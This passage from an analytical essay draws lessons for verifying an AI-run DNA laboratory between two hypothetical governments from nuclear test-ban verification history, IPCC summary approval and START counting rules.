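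Seismologists could also reduce the random error by combining methods. If Z independent methods each have an uncertainty factor K, the combined factor is K raised to the power 1/√Z. With three methods that are each accurate to a factor of 2, this comes to about 1.5. The office's estimates were as follows:

| Method | Uncertainty factor | 95 per cent range for a 150 kt test |
|---|---|---|
| P waves, as then used | 2 | 75–300 kt |
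| Combined seismic methods without calibration | 1.5–1.6 | About 100–225 to 94–240 kt |
| Combined seismic methods with calibration | 1.3 | 115–195 kt |
| Cable at the test site | 1.3 | 115–195 kt |

Whether a given range was good enough remained a political question. The Nixon and Ford administrations had accepted a factor of 2 because they thought one undetected violation would bring little military advantage and they would detect a series of them. The Reagan administration rejected it. In 1988 its arms control director explained the finding of a likely Soviet violation by saying that the United States could not verify compliance beyond reasonable doubt. He treated uncertainty as evidence of guilt, much as a rival might treat a missing proof certificate as evidence that an AI system is dangerous.

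### A cable near the bomb

The Reagan administration wanted to measure Soviet tests on site with a system called CORRTEX. Engineers lower an electrical cable into a hole about ten metres from the nuclear device. When the device explodes, the shock wave crushes and shortens the cable. Instruments record how fast the cable shortens, and analysts estimate the yield by fitting a formula to the record. The method is called hydrodynamic because the rock near the explosion briefly behaves like a fluid.

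The measurement also needed a model, although American officials called it direct. The formula came from American tests, and its results depended on the rock, the position of the cable and the part of the record that analysts chose. For an explosion near 150 kilotons, an error of one metre in the distance changes the estimate by about 50 kilotons. In one American test of 62 kilotons in granite, the data produced estimates from 45 to 175 kilotons before analysts narrowed the time interval. On-site access let the United States replace a doubtful model with one it understood much better.

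Van der Vink and Paine argue that the demand for CORRTEX was largely a way to delay a complete test ban. CORRTEX works only if the host announces a test and lets foreigners prepare for it, so it is useless against secret tests. The US government had dismissed seismic methods as unproven, yet in 1987 it turned down a proposal from members of Congress for 12 American seismic stations in the Soviet Union, which could have supplied the missing evidence. Van der Vink and Paine blame a conflict of interest, because the institutions that judged whether a treaty could be verified opposed further limits on testing.

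They were hardly neutral either. Gregory van der Vink had directed the Office of Technology Assessment's study, which administration witnesses attacked before Congress, and Christopher Paine worked for an environmental group that had set up seismic stations near the Soviet site. Still, some of their evidence comes from the administration's side. Frank Gaffney, who had recently left a senior Pentagon post, wrote in 1988 that some people in government regarded the limitations of CORRTEX "as virtues" because they would slow the move towards a ban. This makes the charge of political misuse convincing for at least part of the administration, though it does not show that every official who doubted the Soviet figures did so in bad faith.

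### The Joint Verification Experiment

In 1988 the two governments agreed on a joint trial. Each would explode a device of 100 to 150 kilotons at its own site and let the other take measurements there with hydrodynamic and seismic equipment.

The first explosion, in Nevada, embarrassed the Americans. According to the *Washington Post*, CORRTEX measured it at 155 to 163 kilotons, over the limit. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that distant Soviet seismic stations, using methods Washington had dismissed, had measured 140 kilotons, the planned yield. American officials argued that the test was legal, and they were probably right, since a reading of 163 is well within CORRTEX's margin of error for a true yield of 140. But Soviet officials could have made the same argument about many Soviet tests.

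The second explosion took place at Shagan River on 14 September. The *New York Times* reported that the American team's on-site hydrodynamic measurements gave 115 kilotons and the Soviet team's gave 122, about 6 per cent more. Sykes found both figures consistent with the relation between P waves and yield that he and his colleagues had worked out for the site. The official results were still secret in 1991, so the public comparison depended on newspaper reports. The governments had also given each other the yields of five earlier tests at each site.

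The Heritage Foundation had warned in 1984 that Moscow could supply false yields that made all its tests look smaller. It wanted independent measurements with a cable, and the joint experiment provided them for one Soviet explosion. After Soviet scientists published a list of earlier yields, Sykes tested their figures another way. He built a formula for estimating yields at Shagan River from explosions elsewhere, correcting for differences in the rock. The three largest explosions on the Soviet list fit this formula very closely. To pass this test, a false list would have had to agree with measurements that the Soviet scientists did not control.

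In February 1990 the Bush administration stopped alleging likely violations and said only that "past evidence suggested" some tests had exceeded the limit. The two governments completed new verification protocols, and on 25 September the Senate unanimously consented to ratification. Better data only partly explains these changes, because the Cold War was also ending. If van der Vink and Paine are right, the dispute lasted so long because the American government did not want the data that could have settled it. Shared calibration ended much of the technical argument, but only after both governments agreed to it.

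### Calibration for an AI laboratory

Governments A and B could copy much of this in their dispute over the automated DNA laboratory. They too could agree on most of a model while disputing one input, the chance that a dangerous order leads to an outbreak. They could exchange data before ratifying an agreement, so that doubts about the model would not prevent the exchange of data needed to reduce them. Each could also send disguised test orders to the other's laboratory and count how many the AI approved. Much as in the experiment at Shagan River, A would then not have to take B's word for how B's system behaved.

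The test orders would not measure the disputed input. A and B could jointly study parts of what happens after a dangerous order goes out, for example by measuring how well people with limited training can grow a harmless microbe, or how fast a health service responds in an exercise. These trials might narrow the gap between 2 in 1,000 and 3 in 100, but A and B would still need a model to combine the results and extend them to a real attack.

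The seismologists did not face this difficulty, because every nuclear test has a yield that instruments can estimate afterwards, and both trial explosions were close to the size in dispute. Nobody can deliberately cause outbreaks to calibrate a model of them, and even ten years without an outbreak would be only weak evidence for A's figure over B's. Analysts could also compare the pattern of more than 200 Soviet tests with the limit, whereas an AI agreement would be meant to prevent even one catastrophe.

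Outsiders would also have less evidence. Seismic waves cross borders, so a station in Norway could record explosions in Kazakhstan without Moscow's consent. A laboratory's orders leave no such signal, so a foreign government would depend much more on access and on records that the operator could alter. Calibration would also go out of date sooner. The rock under Kazakhstan hardly changes between tests, but Sykes still needed separate corrections for three parts of Shagan River. An AI system could behave differently after every update, and a new way to grow a pathogen could change the disputed figure even if the AI stayed the same.

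## Joint expert bodies in test ban talks, 1958 to today

American and Soviet scientists were arguing about seismic models long before the 1974 treaty. In 1958 their governments sent them to Geneva to design a monitoring system together, but the agreement they reached soon collapsed because of new data. Governments later tried two other arrangements: a standing group that designed a data exchange system, and an organisation that processes the data but leaves states to interpret them.

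### The Conference of Experts

The Conference of Experts met from 1 July to 21 August 1958 to work out how to monitor a ban on all nuclear tests. The Soviet and US governments disagreed about its purpose from the start. President Eisenhower had called technical studies "necessary preliminaries" to putting political decisions into effect. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) reports that the Soviet government took this to mean that a treaty would follow, while the US government wanted to find out whether a treaty was feasible.

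Three physicists made up the American delegation, with junior diplomats as observers. The geophysicist Yevgeny Fedorov led the Soviet delegation, which included a very senior diplomat. Britain, France and Canada joined the American team, while Czechoslovakia, Poland and Romania sent their own delegations. In *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, a CIA account of the conference, Scoville writes that the Czechoslovak, Polish and Romanian delegations only presented papers the Soviets had apparently prepared.

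Underground tests caused the most difficulty because small ones look like earthquakes on a seismometer. The experts accepted one way to tell them apart, which was the direction of the first ground motion. An explosion pushes the ground outwards, so the first motion should be upwards at every distant station, whereas for an earthquake it should be downwards at some. The Western experts wanted clear readings from five stations for each event, and they calculated that identifying 1-kiloton tests would require about 650 stations worldwide. The Soviets proposed 100 to 110.

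William Penney, the head of the British delegation, suggested a compromise of 160 to 170 posts on land and ten ships. This system was supposed to identify 90 per cent of earthquakes as strong as a 5-kiloton explosion. Inspectors would have to look into the rest, which the Soviets put at 20 a year and the Americans at 100. Both sides recommended the system, which meant the Soviets accepted 15 to 20 posts on their territory, each with at least 30 staff. Scoville reports that Western delegates who had suspected Moscow of planning secret tests changed their minds.

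The experts did not settle who could order an inspection. The West wanted one after every suspicious event, while the Soviets wanted a commission to decide each case, with a veto for every member.

### New data from Hardtack II

The experts had data from only one underground nuclear test, a 1.7-kiloton American explosion called Rainier. In October 1958, two months after the experts finished, the United States set off several more underground explosions in the Hardtack II series. The signals were only about 60 per cent as strong as seismologists had expected from the Rainier data, and the first motion was harder to see. The best stations near Rainier had apparently given unusually high readings. American seismologists concluded that the system would work as the experts had promised only for explosions of about 20 kilotons or more.

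The US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group* records that officials agreed to show the new data to the Soviet delegation before releasing it to the American public, despite the risk of a leak, and to propose a joint working group. Ambassador James Wadsworth expected the Soviets to be suspicious at first but thought they would probably accept the data as accurate.

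He was too optimistic. Soviet diplomats refused for months to consider the data because the American seismometers were not the type the experts had specified. When scientists from both sides met in November 1959, Fedorov treated the 1958 report as a binding legal document, while the Americans treated it as a scientific estimate that better data could replace.

Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* reconstructs the argument from the verbatim records. The two delegations drew different lines through the Hardtack data to relate an explosion's magnitude to its yield Y in kilotons. The table compares their formulas with two that Richards and Zavales cite from later research.

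| Formula | Magnitude at 1 kt | Magnitude at 5 kt |
|---|---|---|
| American, 1959: 3.65 + log Y | 3.65 | 4.35 |
| Soviet, 1959: 4.2 + ⅔ log Y | 4.20 | 4.67 |
| Nevada, published 1981: 3.92 + 0.81 log Y | 3.92 | 4.49 |
| Kazakhstan, published 1992: 4.45 + 0.75 log Y | 4.45 | 4.97 |

Explosions of lower magnitude are harder to monitor because small earthquakes are more common than large ones. The 1958 experts had estimated that 10,000 earthquakes a year were stronger than a 1-kiloton explosion. The Americans later put the number at 25,000, and the Soviets, in their final report, put it at 3,000.

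The Soviets left out the smaller explosions and all readings from stations 1,100 to 2,500 kilometres away. They had a physical reason for excluding these stations, since a layer deep in the Earth weakens the waves that arrive at roughly those distances. Richards and Zavales count this among the more substantive Soviet objections. But the Soviets already knew the exclusion would help their case when they proposed it, and the American statistician John Tukey accused them of distorting the numbers.

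Signals from Nevada tests turned out to fall between the predictions of the two formulas. But the Americans were mainly worried about Soviet tests, and signals from the later Soviet site in Kazakhstan were stronger than even the Soviet formula predicted. Neither side could have known this in 1959, because the Soviet Union had not yet tested a nuclear device underground. The American estimates were also far too pessimistic about earthquakes. Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from 5-kiloton explosions. By the early 1970s the number was about zero, partly because methods had improved.

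Barth found that every scientist's position matched his nationality, even though the Americans disagreed among themselves about a test ban. He found no evidence that the Soviet scientists disbelieved their own arguments, or that Washington had told its scientists to stress disagreement. But Harold Brown, a physicist in the American delegation, wrote in *Telegram From Harold Brown to McCone* that the Soviets privately admitted that a large cavity could muffle an explosion, then denied it in formal sessions. Brown also had a political aim, because in the same telegram he urged Washington to use the failure of the talks to abandon a comprehensive ban and resume testing.

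The scientists could not agree on a joint statement. They attached to their report one list of agreed improvements and separate Soviet, British and American conclusions. The dispute over data was one of the obstacles to a test ban. The Federation of American Scientists' *F.A.S. Newsletter* (1959) had reported in March that the talks were at a standstill and that the Soviet demand for a veto was a major obstacle.

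In 1960 the two governments nearly found a way around the disputed formula. Both were willing to ban underground tests above magnitude 4.75, a limit that seismologists could check without calculating a yield. This would have restricted the Soviet Union far more, because according to Richards and Zavales, that magnitude corresponds to about 10 kilotons in Nevada but only 2.5 in Kazakhstan. The governments still disagreed about inspections. Washington wanted 20 a year in the Soviet Union, and Moscow offered three. Their 1963 treaty left underground testing legal.

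### The Group of Scientific Experts

After another meeting of experts in 1973, the Swedish researchers Ola Dahlman and Hans Israelsson concluded that occasional meetings would not produce a working system. Sweden proposed a permanent group, and in July 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts. Its mandate was to specify a network of stations, the means of sending data between them, and the centres that would process the data, so its members did not have to rule on whether any government had carried out a test.

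Experts from 27 countries attended at least one of the first four sessions of the Group of Scientific Experts (GSE), according to *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025), a history by an Italian member. The Soviet Union missed the first session but attended later ones. The group's chairmen were Swedish and its first scientific secretary was Norwegian, so neither superpower ran it.

The group divided the data into two levels. Level I was measurements such as a wave's arrival time and amplitude, and Level II was mainly the recordings themselves. The distinction mattered for trust because a measurement depends partly on the analyst's judgement, and a rival who had the recording could measure the wave again.

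The group then tested its design in three large trials. In the first, in 1984, countries exchanged mainly Level I data, much of it over the network that weather services use. The second, in 1991, also included recordings. According to the Conference on Disarmament, 34 countries supplied data from 60 stations for 42 days. Centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia, analysed the results. In the last trial, which began in 1995, the group developed a prototype for a single international data centre. The experts worked mainly with natural earthquakes, so if the Moscow and Arlington centres got different answers, the experts could look for the error without accusing anyone.

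The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear explosions adopted the seismic network that had grown out of these trials. Negotiators also used that network as a model for three others, which detect sound in the oceans, very low-pitched sound in the air, and radioactive material. Much of this favorable account comes from former members of the group, but the scale of the trials supports it. Still, the group worked for almost 20 years before governments negotiated the ban, after the Cold War had ended, and its work gave them a system they could use once they wanted a treaty.

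### Why states kept the verdict

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) in Vienna now runs the monitoring network. Its data centre processes the recordings, locates events and sends the results to member states. The treaty leaves each state to decide whether an event was a nuclear test.

Two governments can accept the same measurements and still differ over how much uncertainty to tolerate, as the Nixon and Reagan administrations did over Soviet yields. The Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that governments must also decide what counts as a significant violation.

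A fixed rule for identifying explosions would not have removed the politics. When scientists tried to write one in 1959, the Soviet criteria would have classified all the underground Hardtack explosions as earthquakes, according to Brown. The Soviets complained that the Western criteria would have exposed most recorded events to inspection. Governments would also be reluctant to show secret intelligence to an international staff, and a staff that declared a member guilty of a violation would probably lose that member's cooperation.

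### The alleged Chinese test of 2020

On 6 February 2026, US Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno accused China of carrying out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. He said China had used decoupling, which means weakening the seismic signal, for instance by exploding the device in a large cavity. *Nuclear Weapons Test Monitor Finds No Evidence for US Claim* quotes him as saying China had prepared for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. China denied the accusation.

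The CTBTO's head, Robert Floyd, replied the same day that its network had detected no event consistent with a nuclear weapon test on that date, and that later analysis had not changed this result, according to JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026). Eleven days later an American official, Christopher Yeaw, said that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event from the Chinese test site at Lop Nur, about 720 kilometres away, according to WBHM's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*. He saw "very little possibility" that it was anything but a single explosion.

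In a second statement, the CTBTO (2026) said its network had recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart. Their published coordinates are about 60 kilometres apart, which is hard to reconcile with a single explosion, although locations estimated from such a weak signal may be quite inaccurate. The network can identify explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, and these events were far below that level. The organisation said it could not confidently assess their cause from these data alone.

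The two statements are compatible, but the first sounded more exonerating than the data justified. Dando, an independent seismologist, told NPR (2026) that the signal was weak, that only one station had recorded it, and that it could still have been natural. In his view, nobody could confirm or rule out a nuclear test.

The estimated yield depends heavily on which formula is used. For magnitude 2.75, the Nevada formula in the table gives about 36 tonnes and the Kazakh formula about 5. Both estimates are rough, because neither formula was made for Lop Nur and the magnitude is far below those of the tests used to derive them. If decoupling hid nine-tenths of the yield, the true figures would be about 360 and 50 tonnes. Assuming decoupling therefore makes a very weak signal compatible with a much larger test, but it is not evidence that one took place.

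The public evidence neither confirms nor rules out the American claim about China. The treaty provides further ways to settle such disputes, but only once it enters into force, which still requires nine more ratifications. According to a statement by the CTBTO's Group of Eminent Persons (CTBTO, 2019), the treaty bans every nuclear explosion, whatever its yield. A state could therefore violate it with a test too small for the monitoring network to identify.

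### A joint body for AI

Governments A and B could give a joint body a similar mandate for their DNA laboratory. The body's staff would run both outbreak models on the same data, publish the results and leave the governments to decide whether the laboratory had broken the agreement. This would make it easier for both to keep cooperating, but it would also let disputes drag on. The question of what happened at Lop Nur in 2020 can stay open for years, but A and B would need to decide in advance whether the laboratory should run or close during a dispute. They could also let the body give binding answers to narrow questions, such as whether a proof certificate is valid or whether a trial followed the agreed method.

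The choice of members probably matters less than it seems. Governments sent both the scientists who quarrelled in 1959 and the experts in the later group that spent 20 years designing a network. The scientists in 1959 were arguing over numbers with immediate diplomatic consequences, while the later group could test its methods on earthquakes. Members who represented only themselves might speak more freely but would still need the governments' data. A sensible compromise would be government experts with a chair from a third country, and outside scientists with access to the same records. Existing scientific panels on AI would offer some experience in choosing such people.

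A rule for revising the model may be the most important thing to settle early. If government B ran a trial and found that untrained people can grow a microbe more easily than government A's model assumes, A could object that B used the wrong method, much as the Soviets objected to the American seismometers. To prevent this, the two governments could agree before each trial on the method and which data to leave out. Each would hand over its raw records and let the other repeat the work. Regular reviews would also let either side propose changes to the model without first accusing the other of cheating.

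They could also agree in advance on how to respond to new data. After Hardtack II, an American panel found that each post could detect the first motion much more easily with 100 seismometers than with 10. If the 1958 report had provided for such upgrades when signals proved weaker than expected, the new data would have threatened the agreement less. For the laboratory, they could agree that if the estimated danger from each bad order rises, the AI's chance of approving one must fall. If the chance that a dangerous order leads to an outbreak rose to 2 in 100, the AI would have to cut its yearly chance of approving one from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200 to keep the total risk at the limit of 1 in 10,000. A could then keep its laboratory open by improving the AI instead of disputing B's data.

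## How governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line

The members of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) go further than the test ban experts did, because they agree on a scientific text sentence by sentence. Two UN agencies founded the panel in 1988, and it has 195 member states. Every five to seven years, hundreds of scientists review the published literature for the panel, which does no research of its own. Government delegates then go through the summary with the authors in the room. Bodies that assess AI for governments, such as the UN's scientific panel, have a much shorter record. If governments A and B wanted to approve a world model together, the IPCC's procedure would be an obvious one to copy.

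### Who writes and who endorses

Governments first approve an outline of each report. De Pryck writes in *Governmental Approval*, a study of the process, that some governments have tried to keep terms such as "fossil fuel" out of even the outline.

Under the IPCC (2013) procedures, governments and observer organisations nominate experts, but an elected bureau of climate experts selects the authors and may choose people nobody nominated. The authors must report conflicting views that have significant scientific support. Other experts review the first draft, usually for eight weeks. Governments and experts then review a second draft for at least eight weeks, and governments comment once more on the summary before they meet. Each chapter normally has two to four review editors, who cannot be among its authors. The IPCC later publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies.

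The governments' endorsement has three levels:

| Level | What governments do | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Discuss and agree on every line | Summaries for policymakers |
| Adoption | Endorse the text section by section | The longer part of the synthesis report, which combines the other volumes |
| Acceptance | Agree that the text is comprehensive, objective and balanced, without debating its lines | The chapters |

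Governments debate only a small part of what the scientists write. In the 2013–2014 assessment, each full volume was about 2,000 pages long, according to Resources' *Understanding the IPCC*. The technical summary was under 100 pages, and the summary for policymakers was a third as long.

By approving a summary, governments confirm that it is consistent with the chapters, and they should consult the lead authors to make sure it is. An edit that delegates negotiate in the summary can also lead to changes in the underlying chapters. Once governments have accepted a chapter, its authors may make substantial changes only to bring it into line with the summary, and they must list those changes in writing.

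### A week in the plenary

An approval session usually lasts a week. Delegates see each sentence on a screen, and the authors answer objections and propose new wording. If a few delegations remain unhappy, they meet the authors in a "huddle" at the back of the room. If many do, the chair sets up a contact group under two government delegates, one from a developed and one from a developing country. A sentence passes when nobody asks to speak against it. If the delegates still cannot agree, they can delete the sentence or record the disagreement in a footnote or in the minutes.

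The authors have no formal veto, but the IPCC would face severe criticism if governments changed a finding without the authors' consent. De Pryck retells how governments nearly deleted a paragraph on climate justice in 2014. The authors threatened to resign, and the delegates reached an agreement the next day.

Aditi Mukherji, a lead author of a later report, told Telegraph India (*As world gasps over Trump-Zelenskyy clash*) that governments negotiate the wording but not the science, because authors "hold the final pen". This control limits what delegates can insert, but it is a weaker safeguard against removals, because a summary that omits a finding may still be accurate in every line.

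### The human influence sentence of 1995

The best-known quarrel over a single word took place in Madrid in November 1995, when delegates debated whether people were already changing the climate. An earlier version had called the human influence "appreciable". Saudi Arabia and Kuwait led the objections, stressing how much was still uncertain. After long discussion, the delegates agreed that the balance of evidence suggested "a discernible human influence on global climate".

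"Appreciable" suggests that the influence is fairly large, while "discernible" means only that scientists can detect it. "Discernible" was arguably the better word, because the chapter was about detecting climate change and its causes. It was also vague enough for governments with very different views to accept. Later reports gave the same finding a probability, which rose from at least 66 per cent in 2001 to at least 95 per cent in 2013.

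After the meeting, the chapter's lead author, Ben Santer, revised it in response to review comments and the discussion in Madrid. He also removed a concluding summary that the other chapters did not have. In 1996 the physicist Frederick Seitz wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that the scientists had deleted sceptical passages to deceive policymakers. The chapter still discussed the uncertainties at length, and the IPCC maintained that its rules allowed the changes. The accusation was weak, but it was easy to make because the scientists had changed the chapter after governments negotiated the summary. A and B would be wise to forbid changing a model only to make it match a conclusion they have already approved.

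### The missing figures of 2014

The 2014 dispute was about data that hardly anyone said were wrong. The draft summary on reducing emissions included figures that grouped countries by region or income. Mach, Freeman and colleagues (2016), in *A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries*, found that three of these figures, with ten panels in total, did not appear in the final version.

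Governments were negotiating the Paris Agreement at the time. The UN climate convention of 1992 had divided countries into developed and developing, and the Kyoto Protocol required only developed countries to cut their emissions. Grouping countries by income showed how quickly emissions had grown in middle-income countries, which suggested a different way to share the burden. Emerging economies were prominent among the objectors. Delegates also cut the section on international cooperation by two-thirds and clashed over a paragraph on how well the Kyoto Protocol had worked.

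Emissions by income group stayed in the technical summary and the chapters, and the chapter on international cooperation still assessed the Kyoto Protocol. But ministers and journalists mostly read the Summary for Policymakers, which some authors complained had become a summary *by* policymakers.

### What the studies found

Mach and colleagues compared the drafts that governments received with the final versions of eight summaries, four from 2007 and four from 2013 and 2014. Every summary grew, by between 17 and 53 per cent. The passages that were most sensitive in the later four did not all fare alike:

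| Subject | Words in draft | Words in final version |
|---|---|---|
| Observed rise in temperature | 132 | 217 |
| The apparent "hiatus" in warming | 54 | 128 |
| Total emissions and climate targets | 145 | 275 |
| Global economic impacts | 113 | 259 |
| International cooperation | 677 | 233 |
| Box on dangerous climate change, impacts summary | 445 | 593 |
| Box on dangerous climate change, synthesis report | 156 | 0 |

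Governments usually added words when a subject was sensitive, but removed material when they could not agree. The two boxes drew on the same article of the climate convention, so the subject alone did not decide the outcome. Mach and colleagues think that the mood of a session and the skill of its chairs also matter.

Mach and colleagues then classified all 886 changes to the summary on climate impacts. The summary's authors had made about two-thirds of them before the meeting, in response to written comments, mainly to improve clarity, rigour and explanation. The 288 changes made in the plenary more often concerned relevance to policy, additional examples and emphasis. Only about 6 per cent of the purposes that the researchers assigned to the plenary changes concerned how strongly the text qualified a finding.

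This is moderate evidence against the idea that delegates spend the week weakening sentences. Christopher Field, one of the study's authors, had co-chaired the group that wrote this summary, and the team judged the purpose of each change themselves. They had also chosen a fairly harmonious case. Revisions to the impacts summary deleted 12 words for every 100 they added, compared with 33 for the summary on reducing emissions. Counting words also doesn't show whether an addition is a helpful explanation or a caveat.

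Ethnographers have watched the approval sessions. De Pryck (2021), in *Intergovernmental Expert Consensus in the Making*, studied the summary of the 2014 synthesis report and concluded that participants reach consensus on the document as a whole, not on individual statements. Authors and governments each try to get their perspective into the text and tolerate others' sentences in return. Political scientists and other observers have complained that the summaries are abstract and avoid naming those responsible. For example, according to EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text*, Finland wanted the summary in 2023 to call fossil fuels the root cause of climate change, but Saudi Arabia objected and the final text did not include the line.

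Line-by-line approval dilutes the findings, mostly by omission and mostly where a finding affects a negotiation already under way. The usual defence is that the loss is worth it because a government cannot dispute in a negotiation what it has already approved. In 2009 the IPCC's chairman, Rajendra Pachauri, told heads of government that because they had approved the latest report, they had "full ownership of its contents".

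### Approved but not endorsed

The 1.5°C report of 2018 tested that defence. Delegates approved its summary in South Korea on 6 October, nearly a day late. At the closing session, the United States said its approval did not mean it endorsed all the key messages, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 1–6 October 2018* (2018). Saudi Arabia recorded its "substantial disagreement" with references to the Paris Agreement and national climate pledges.

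The United States relied on the difference between approval and acceptance. It argued that it did not endorse the chapters, because governments had not negotiated them line by line, and that approving the summary did not mean endorsing its findings, because the summary rested on those chapters. Bose (2018) points out in *New IPCC report on global warming of 1.5°C adopted* that the American delegation had been very vocal throughout the line-by-line talks. An IPCC (2018) factsheet describes endorsement as acknowledging that a report is "a definitive assessment", which is hard to reconcile with the American position.

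Two months later, at the UN climate conference in Katowice, almost 200 countries discussed how to respond to the report they had asked for. Most wanted to "welcome" it, but the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait would agree only to "note" it. The US State Department said that welcoming the report "would denote endorsement", McGrath (2018) reported for the BBC. The conference eventually welcomed the report's "timely completion" rather than the report itself.

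In February 2025 the United States missed an IPCC session for the first time in the panel's history, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–28 February 2025* (2025). In January 2026 President Trump announced that the country would leave the IPCC, the UN climate convention and 64 other organisations, El Financiero's *El mayor desafío climático* (2026) reported. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the bodies redundant, badly run and contrary to American interests.

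Pachauri's claim is too strong. A government can approve every line and disown the result the same afternoon, and a later government can leave altogether. But approval still has some effect. The four countries in Katowice could not alter the approved summary, and others went on using it. Campaigners cite the summaries in climate lawsuits, and international courts have cited IPCC reports in their rulings. An approved model might be useful to A and B in much the same way. It would not stop A from changing its mind, but it would give B, A's allies and A's own critics a text to cite against it.

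Governments can also obstruct the process without disputing any finding. By October 2026 the IPCC's members had argued for nearly three years about when to publish their next assessment. *Inside the deadlock at the world's top climate science body* (2026), a Reuters report, calls the impasse unprecedented. More than 30 countries want the reports before governments review progress under the Paris Agreement in November 2028. India, China, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kenya want more time, so that scientists from poorer countries can take part properly. That is a fair concern, but a delay would also suit any government that prefers to hold the review without the new findings. Regular reviews of A and B's model would need fixed dates to prevent similar delays.

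### From a sentence to a parameter

Suppose A and B tried to approve their outbreak model the way the IPCC approves its summaries. They could probably agree within an hour that a dangerous order from the DNA laboratory is "very unlikely" to lead to an outbreak. On the IPCC's scale, this phrase covers any probability up to 10 per cent, so it fits both A's figure of 2 in 1,000 and B's of 3 in 100. But the laboratory meets the safety limit only if the probability is at most 1 in 100, and the governments still would not have settled whether it does. Someone would also have to enter a number or a range, because a verifier cannot calculate with "very unlikely".

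The IPCC's own closest experience with this came in 2013, when governments discussed the carbon budget. The idea rests on a nearly linear relation between warming and the total amount of carbon dioxide that people have ever emitted:

warming = k × total emissions

According to *Changing climate change*, a study of how the idea got into the report, this was among the most controversial parts of the summary and reportedly the last delegates approved. China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed the reference to total emissions. Critics said the figure showing the relation ignored other greenhouse gases.

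The governments kept the relation, and the summary they approved put k at between 0.8 and 2.5°C per 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon. At those values, 2°C of warming from carbon dioxide alone would take between 800 and 2,500 billion tonnes. Governments can therefore approve a quantitative relation if its constant can be given as a range. The same summary gave a range for the climate's long-term response to a doubling of carbon dioxide but no best estimate, because the lines of evidence disagreed. A wide range is harmless in a report that leaves decisions to others, but a range from A's figure to B's would leave the laboratory's licence undecided.

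The IPCC also publishes equations for calculating national emissions. Most multiply an activity, such as the amount of coal a country burns, by an emission factor. Governments accept the chapters containing these equations without approving them line by line, and adopt only an overview, section by section. *Refining national greenhouse gas inventories* criticises the drafting for relying on experts' own synthesis of the literature, which leaves room for individual interpretation. A country may replace a default factor with its own if it documents the reasons. This works well when each country calculates its own emissions, but A and B would apply different factors to the same laboratory.

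The compromises that De Pryck observed would be difficult to reproduce in a model. A summary can include sentences from two governments and let readers decide which to give more weight, but a multiplication in a model has room for only one of their figures. Delegates can also delete a sentence from a summary and the rest will still make sense. If A and B deleted the chance that a dangerous order leads to an outbreak, the model could no longer produce a total, and if they set that chance to zero instead, every laboratory would look safe.

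They could keep both figures and run the model twice. With ten disputed inputs and two values for each, there would be 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions, which a computer could handle easily if each run is short. If the laboratory passes in every version, the governments can stop arguing about the inputs. If the result changes with only one input, they know to spend their money on trials of that input. If the versions still give different results, A and B would need a way to combine them or bargain over them.

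A single amendment can also have effects that nobody in the room notices. Most of the 288 changes that delegates made to the impacts summary altered a sentence or a table entry, whereas changing one input of a model alters every result that depends on it, perhaps for laboratories that nobody was discussing. A and B should therefore see every result an amendment would change before they approve it, although each would then know which value suits it. In 2018 IPCC delegates settled the detailed paragraphs of each subsection before they returned to its headline statement. A and B could similarly agree on their inputs before they calculate the total. Either could still run the model in private, so an agreed method of measurement would protect them better than settling the inputs first.

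A model would be easier to approve than a summary in one respect, because a program can recalculate every headline figure and report any that doesn't match, whereas IPCC authors have to judge whether a shortened sentence still matches a chapter. People would still have to judge the model's inputs, and they may work for one of the governments. IPCC authors could threaten to resign in 2014 because the delegates needed them and could not give them orders. A and B would need modellers who are equally free to refuse an unsupported number.

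A and B could hardly approve a large model line by line. IPCC delegates need a week to approve a summary of about 10,000 words, and a model of outbreaks could run to many thousands of lines of code. The two governments would more likely approve a short list of disputed inputs and accept the rest on their experts' advice. That would recreate the gap the United States used in 2018, since A could later say it had never agreed to the code behind the numbers. The agreement should therefore state that, for the purpose of licensing the laboratory, both governments will treat the whole accepted model as correct until they agree to amend it.

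## Counting rules that bind one side more than the other

Governments A and B could agree on every input to their outbreak model and still sign a specification that burdens one of them far more than the other. Suppose the specification covers only laboratories that fill more than 10,000 DNA orders a year. A has one laboratory, which fills 50,000, while B has ten that fill 5,000 each. Both countries fill the same number of orders, but only A has to prove that it complies.

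Arms control treaties often bind one side more than the other because many of them use counting rules instead of counting weapons directly. These rules fix how much an item counts towards a limit, regardless of its actual number or capacity.

### How START counted a bomber

START I, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, allowed each side 6,000 warheads on 1,600 deployed missiles and bombers. According to the official American commentary, the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty Text*, a warhead in the treaty is "not a physical object, but a unit of account".

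Article III of the United States Department of State's *START Treaty* sets the counting rules for bombers. An American bomber equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as ten warheads, and a Soviet one as eight. These figures applied to the first 150 American and the first 180 Soviet bombers of this kind. Each additional bomber counted as the number of missiles it was equipped to carry. A nuclear bomber not equipped for such missiles counted as one warhead, however many bombs it could hold.

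The different figures for the two fleets were fairer than they look, because the treaty counted half of each bomber's maximum load. A B-52 could carry 20 cruise missiles and a Soviet bomber up to 16. The totals at the two ceilings were also close, at 1,500 and 1,440.

New START, signed in 2010, had a simpler rule. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty*, it limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, counting the actual number on missiles and one for each deployed heavy bomber. A single B-52 with room for 20 cruise missiles therefore counted very differently over the years:

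| Rule | Warheads counted |
|---|---|
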